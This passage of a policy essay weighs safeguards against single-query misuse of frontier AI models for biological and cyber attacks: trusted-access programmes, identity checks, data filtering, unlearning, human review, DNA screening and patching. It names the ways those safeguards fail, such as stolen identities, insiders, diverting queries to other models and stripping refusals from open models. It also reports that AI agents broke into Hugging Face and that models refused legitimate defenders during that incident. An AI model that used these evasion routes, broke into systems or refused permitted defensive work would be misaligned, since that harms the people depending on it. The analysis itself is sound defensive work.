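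Even the lower limit, one in 17,000, would be about 6,000 people on a service with 100 million users. Contractors may also differ from the public, since they were paid to use the models and had passed at least some vetting by the vendors.

### Would the risk of being identified deter someone with one question?

A review that comes too late to stop an attack could still deter people who expect the company to identify them. No published study appears to have measured this effect. The risk to the user depends on several steps succeeding. Suppose a later review flags half of all dangerous single requests, investigators can link half of the flagged accounts to a real person, and the authorities act in one in five of those cases. A user who makes such a request then faces a 5 per cent chance of consequences.

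A 5 per cent chance of being identified later might be enough to stop a scientist with a career to lose. An employee using a company account would probably take the risk more seriously, because the employer knows who they are and may receive the flag. But the risk would not deter someone who expects to die in the attack, as the attackers in Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge both did. It would also do little to deter researchers whose government supports the work, unless they fear exposure abroad.

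The chikungunya platform shows that a ban may do little to deter a determined operator. It started sending sensitive questions to other companies' models because Claude refused to answer them and the platform's developer wanted to keep customers happy. This is evidence that blocking diverts people, but it doesn't show that they feared a later review.

People who fear a review can also switch to an open-weight model on their own computers. If that model can answer the question, deterrence only moves the misuse to where nobody will find it. If only the strongest models can answer it, the threat of identification is more effective, because the user must either risk being identified or go without the answer. Users take that risk with every question, so someone who needs only one answer takes it just once.

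## What protects against misuse that leaves almost no pattern?

An AI company can guard against dangerous questions without detecting them, by checking who its users are before giving them access to a model that can answer, or by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. Other organisations can stop an attack at a later step, such as when the attacker orders DNA, regardless of what the attacker has already learned. These measures help against low-volume misuse only if they work even when someone sends a single query.

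### Checking users before the first query

In his 2024 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt proposed handling biology in a separate model. An AI company would remove biological data, especially on virology and synthetic biology, from its main model's training data and confirm that the model is weak in the subject. It would then train a second model on the removed data and sell access to it separately. Customers would have to submit a passport or similar document, which would make it harder to open several accounts and help prosecutors identify anyone who misused the model. They would also pay perhaps five times the normal price, which would discourage unnecessary use and help fund monitoring.

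Someone who asks the main model a dangerous biology question gets little help, even on the first try. For customers who pass the check, however, the plan relies on their needing many queries. Greenblatt would test it by having experts attempt about 50 varied dangerous queries and confirming that they would almost certainly be caught, but this would provide little evidence about a customer who needs only one. His optional suggestion that reviewers read at least a few queries from every user would help more, because they would always read the query of someone who sent only one. They would probably read it after the model had answered, but they would know who had asked.

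*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that a general service verify users according to the topic of their request. Experts sort the model's possible answers into categories and decide what proof each category requires. In its pathogen biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, some laboratory protocols require an identity check, and more sensitive questions about viruses require a government biosafety certificate. The system refuses dual-use requests by default, so it can stop an unverified user's first query, provided it recognises the topic.

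Commercial identity checks cost less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. The proposal is only a design, though, and the 0.85 per cent figure doesn't show how many attackers the checks would stop.

An identity check shows who someone is but little about what they intend. Wybitul expects it mainly to deter people and leave a trail for investigators. A biosafety certificate is better evidence, because another institution has judged that the holder can handle dangerous material responsibly.

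Giving some users fewer restrictions does not by itself make anyone safer. It helps because the company can then restrict everyone else more tightly. Suppose a public filter has to let working biologists through and therefore misses 20 per cent of single dangerous requests. If the biologists move to a trusted programme, the company can tighten the filter until it misses only 2 per cent. Let a be the chance that an attacker gets a trusted account, which will answer the question, and m the share of dangerous requests that the public filter misses. The attacker's chance of getting an answer is then:

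a + (1 − a) × m

If one attacker in 100 gets a trusted account, the chance falls from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. If one in five does, the chance rises to about 22 per cent, so the company would have been safer without the programme.

### Who has access now

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to only around 50 organisations, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). Its successor, Mythos 5.1, is the same model as the public Fable 5.1 but has looser safeguards. Anthropic offers it through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. At launch, only a set of US organisations could use it, while Anthropic worked with the US government to admit others in the US and abroad.

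OpenAI has given many more people access, though to less capable models. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a web summary of the company's plans, describes an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Rosa Del Mar's *Cyber-Specialized Model Variant And Policy Tuning* (2026), a daily news digest, reports that applicants proved their identity with a photo of a government document, which a company called Persona processed.

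OpenAI was more careful with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as critical for cybersecurity. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that only a small group of "alpha testers" could use its full hacking abilities at first. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. The company also trained Astra to refuse more often. In one test it refused 91.5 per cent of inappropriate cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If real requests resembled the test, Astra would still fail to refuse about one in 12 inappropriate requests, and a filter would have to stop them.

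OpenAI has since opened these functions to more organisations through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, which has two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals and organisations can apply for Blue, which loosens the safeguards on some models for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Red, normally available only to businesses, covers authorised attacks on a client's systems and research into new flaws. Most Blue users get Astra with its standard safeguards, while organisations with Red approval get it with looser ones. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, requires further approval and a verified security set-up.

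OpenAI judges applicants for Daybreak on their identity, the risk, the intended use and how much they could strengthen other people's security. Approved organisations may use it only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not share access with customers.

Access for biologists has come more slowly. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company, and considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. Anthropic had enrolled only its first life scientists when it released Mythos 5.1.

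### Stolen and dishonest accounts

A dishonest user with a trusted account may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI's Daybreak Red includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can find unknown flaws and develop chains of exploits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. An approved tester who misused it once would be making the same request that approved testers make every day.

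Vetting is weakest against the people who may need the fewest queries. The disgruntled virologist whom biosecurity researchers worry about would probably have a real degree, employer and biosafety certificate. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vetting may fail to predict whether someone will turn malicious later. It also warns that people can use stolen identities to defeat identity checks, or shell companies to get past suppliers' customer checks.

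Stealing an account has much the same effect, because the thief gets its owner's permissions. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties ran the campaign entirely on stolen keys. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, organisations using Daybreak tools had to protect their accounts with hardware security keys or an equivalent from June 2026. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key alone should be useless to an outsider. These measures do little to stop misuse by someone who works for the approved organisation.

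The number of accounts matters more than it would for persistent misuse, because one bad account may need only one query. Suppose each trusted account has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of being stolen or misused. With 50 accounts, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 5 per cent. With 1,000 it is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is almost 100 per cent. Fifty organisations could easily have 1,000 users in total. OpenAI reduces the number of accounts with access by leaving Daybreak off until an administrator chooses which employees or projects can use it.

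A company can still monitor trusted users closely, and it knows whom to report. But if the misuse takes only one query, the company would usually learn of it only after the user had the answer. Trusted access therefore protects well against strangers but much less well against insiders.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have, so removing dangerous knowledge could stop even a single, perfectly disguised request. The most direct method is to filter the training data. Before training begins, developers use keywords or classifiers to find and remove documents on topics such as weapons development.

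*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports one of the strongest public results. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. The models lacked much of the dangerous biological knowledge and showed no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. They were also substantially resistant to the researchers' attempts to restore that knowledge through further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation or found with a search tool.

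This limitation matters a great deal for low-volume misuse. A novice who asks a filtered model for a plan should get a poor one, but an expert with one obstacle left can supply papers, data and a description of the problem, and may need the model only to reason about them. The models in the study were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which are better at inferring information missing from their training data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that dangerous abilities can emerge when a model combines facts that seem harmless on their own.

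Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a model after training, which is called unlearning. Unlearning is cheaper than training a new model, but the results have been fragile. Wybitul notes that many methods hide knowledge without removing it, and the Frontier Model Forum says people can sometimes recover it with particular prompts or a little retraining.

Both methods also hinder science, because knowledge that could help someone modify a pathogen also helps scientists develop vaccines. Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to particular targets, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly 50 per cent worked, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in typical projects. A model trained without most of molecular biology would probably be much less useful for this work.

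Greenblatt's second model would preserve such uses for verified customers. Wybitul thinks companies could not afford to train and maintain a separate model for every combination of permissions, and suggests keeping knowledge of each sensitive subject in its own small module inside one model. The module would switch on when a question required that knowledge, and the system would then check the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose access to its knowledge. The idea is attractive for single queries because the check would not depend on a filter recognising disguised wording, but it remains entirely theoretical.

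A more aggressive proposal is to train a model on plausible but false information about dangerous procedures. Someone who asked once might get a wrong answer without knowing it. But this could mislead legitimate researchers too, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that it could affect the model's reliability in unpredictable ways. An expert would also be more likely than a novice to spot the error.

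### Having a person read every request

A company or university could have a specialist approve every request to a narrow biological tool, such as one that designs proteins, before the tool runs. The reviewer could ask who wants the result and why, and refuse until the answers made sense. This works as well for one request as for 100, because the reviewer doesn't need to find a pattern.

Review on this scale is practical. If a tool receives 100 requests a day and each takes 30 minutes to check, six or seven full-time reviewers could handle them. The delay may also be tolerable, since laboratories often spend weeks testing a design.

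A general chatbot that receives ten million messages a day would need more than 200,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts to spend ten minutes on each message. If specialists read only the 0.85 per cent that Wybitul estimates are about pathogens, the company would still need about 1,800 of them, and students would wait hours for answers to homework questions. To make the work manageable, the company would have to let a classifier choose which messages the reviewers read, and they would never see a single request that the classifier missed.

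Even complete review would be imperfect. The specialists in Anthropic's trials disagreed about which biological reports were alarming, and judging the output of a design tool may be harder. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described automated monitoring of these tools as only theoretical, while restrictions on who may use them were already common. But many of the tools are open-source, and anyone who runs a copy privately avoids both review and the restrictions.

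### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who plans to build a pathogen from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA or RNA, which many laboratories order from specialist companies. The company screens the order by comparing the sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checking that the customer is a real institution or researcher with a legitimate purpose. If either check raises concern, the company can refuse to make the material.

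Screening doesn't depend on how many queries the buyer sent, which AI model answered them, or whether the buyer used AI at all, so it can act as an independent safeguard. Suppose a filter misses 5 per cent of single dangerous requests and screening misses 20 per cent of the orders that follow. If the failures are independent, 1 per cent of attempts get past both.

In practice, screening is incomplete. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that screen voluntarily, has said that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But an attacker can choose a supplier outside the group, so this figure is not the chance that an attacker would be stopped. Companies that screen may also miss some dangerous sequences because their databases are incomplete.

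Screening was also not legally mandated as of July 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A 2024 US framework made federal research funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover private buyers, and President Trump ordered its revision in May 2025. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Requiring every supplier to screen would do more than imposing stricter requirements on those that already do.

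Screening cannot stop a group that already has the organism it wants, or one planning a chemical attack. Aum Shinrikyo had its weapon by 1995 but lacked a good way to release it, so a barrier at the supply stage would have come too late. Some of the remaining routes have other controls, including export rules for dangerous materials, vetting of staff in high-security laboratories, and oversight of automated laboratories that run experiments for customers.

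### Fixing software flaws first

An exploit is worthless once everyone has patched the flaw it targets. If defenders have fixed 60 per cent of the flaws that a new model can find, an attacker who uses the same model to find one at random has only a 40 per cent chance of getting one that is still unpatched, whether the search takes one query or thousands.

AI companies give defenders access before the public mainly so that defenders can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. In Anthropic's Claude Security, Mythos 5.1 scans an organisation's code and suggests patches for people to review. OpenAI's Daybreak has a similar tool that searches code continuously. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit, and Forlini reports that OpenAI was disclosing both to the software's maintainers. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse for government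 agencies to deal with vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part.

Anthropic has gone further by letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to find flaws, although it still blocks the model from writing exploits. This should help the many programmers who would never apply to a trusted programme. But an attacker can also ask the model where a flaw is and then write the exploit without its help. Whether the change makes the public safer depends on whether defenders can fix flaws faster than skilled attackers can exploit them.

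Finding flaws is now easier than getting them fixed, as the slow response to Mythos Preview's findings showed. The law only partly addresses this. A 2021 directive ordered US civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, but it does not bind private companies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, required manufacturers to report such flaws from September 2026 and scheduled most of its other duties, including providing security updates, to start in December 2027.

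### Students, small laboratories and urgent work

Verification favours people with well-known employers. OpenAI's biology programme excludes laboratories without a service agreement, and self-employed security testers normally can't apply for Daybreak Red. When Mythos 5.1 was released, laboratories outside the United States couldn't use it, however careful their work. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirms that most biology and chemistry researchers would be limited to the company's Opus models for now.

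Wybitul replies that a company can limit verification to requests it would otherwise refuse. Nobody is then worse off, because a student who can't or won't verify gets the same refusal as before. For researchers whose countries don't issue the necessary certificates, the company could work with regional authorities and approve people manually in the meantime.

Trusted access is a good answer to complaints about existing refusals, but it stops more single-query attackers only if the company also tightens the rules for unverified users, and then some students will lose answers they used to get. The order of these steps also matters. Anthropic blocked almost all biology on Fable 5 before it had a way to admit professional biologists, and it argued that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

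Defenders may not have time to apply for approval to use less-restricted models during an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the leading models had often refused requests from many defenders. Organisations that might need these models can get approval before an emergency, but small ones are the least likely to have done so.

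### Privacy

An identity check links a user's real name to their questions, which may be very sensitive. A leak could expose a patient's illness or a company's unpatched flaws, and a government could demand the records. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and auditing systems such as Clio, which report on groups of users. But Clio hides rare conversations to protect people's privacy, so in that form it would also hide a single harmful request.

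Greenblatt is more willing to accept the loss of privacy. He thinks companies should tell users that queries to powerful models aren't private, just as an email to a contractor isn't. That seems reasonable for a specialist service that a few thousand professionals choose to join. It is much harder to defend for a chatbot that people also use to discuss their health or marriage. Limiting verification to a few dangerous subjects would leave most of those conversations anonymous.

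If an AI company checks its customers more carefully at the start, it could also read fewer of their questions later. A company that has confirmed a hospital's identity and purpose may not need its staff to see the hospital's questions. But then a dishonest hospital employee could go unnoticed by anyone outside the hospital.

### Open-weight models

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider can check who they are or filter the answers, and they can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Greenblatt says his proposals do not help with such models. He suggests that developers keep a model closed if it makes biological weapons substantially easier to build, at least until other defences are strong enough.

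Restricting a model's answers is much easier to justify when only the strongest closed models can give them. The restrictions then delay attackers until open models catch up, though in cybersecurity that may take only months. When attackers can get the same answers elsewhere, critics can reasonably ask why a company should inconvenience its own users. In the Amazon case, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, found the same flaws as Fable 5, so blocking those answers protected almost nobody.

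The value of that time depends on how people use it. In cybersecurity, defenders can fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. In biology, governments could extend screening to every DNA supplier. If nobody does this work, restricted access only postpones the harm. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that the safeguards on closed models may eventually become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without them.

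Filtering training data is the only safeguard inside a model that remains largely intact after people download the model, so it is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. However, the developer has to choose to filter, and can't correct that choice after release.

The table compares the measures against someone who needs a single answer.

| Measure | What it needs | What it stops | Where it fails |
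|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Reliable documents and a way to recognise restricted topics | Anonymous users, and some who fear being identified | Stolen identities; people willing to be identified |
| Trusted access | Vetting of purpose and employer, secure accounts, stricter rules for everyone else | Most outsiders, from the first query | Dishonest insiders and stolen accounts |
| Training-data filtering | A decision before training, and an accurate filter | Novices who rely on the model's own knowledge, even with a jailbreak or an open model | Experts who supply the missing information; legitimate science loses help |
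| Human review of every request | Few requests, expert reviewers and users who can wait | Suspicious requests, before any answer | General chatbots, private copies, convincing cover stories |
| DNA synthesis screening | Participation by all suppliers and up-to-date databases | Orders for recognised dangerous sequences, whatever AI the buyer used | Suppliers that don't screen; attackers who already have the material; chemical attacks |
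| Finding and patching flaws | Early access for defenders, maintainers with time, users who install updates | Exploits for flaws that users have patched | Flaws nobody has reported; the period before users update |
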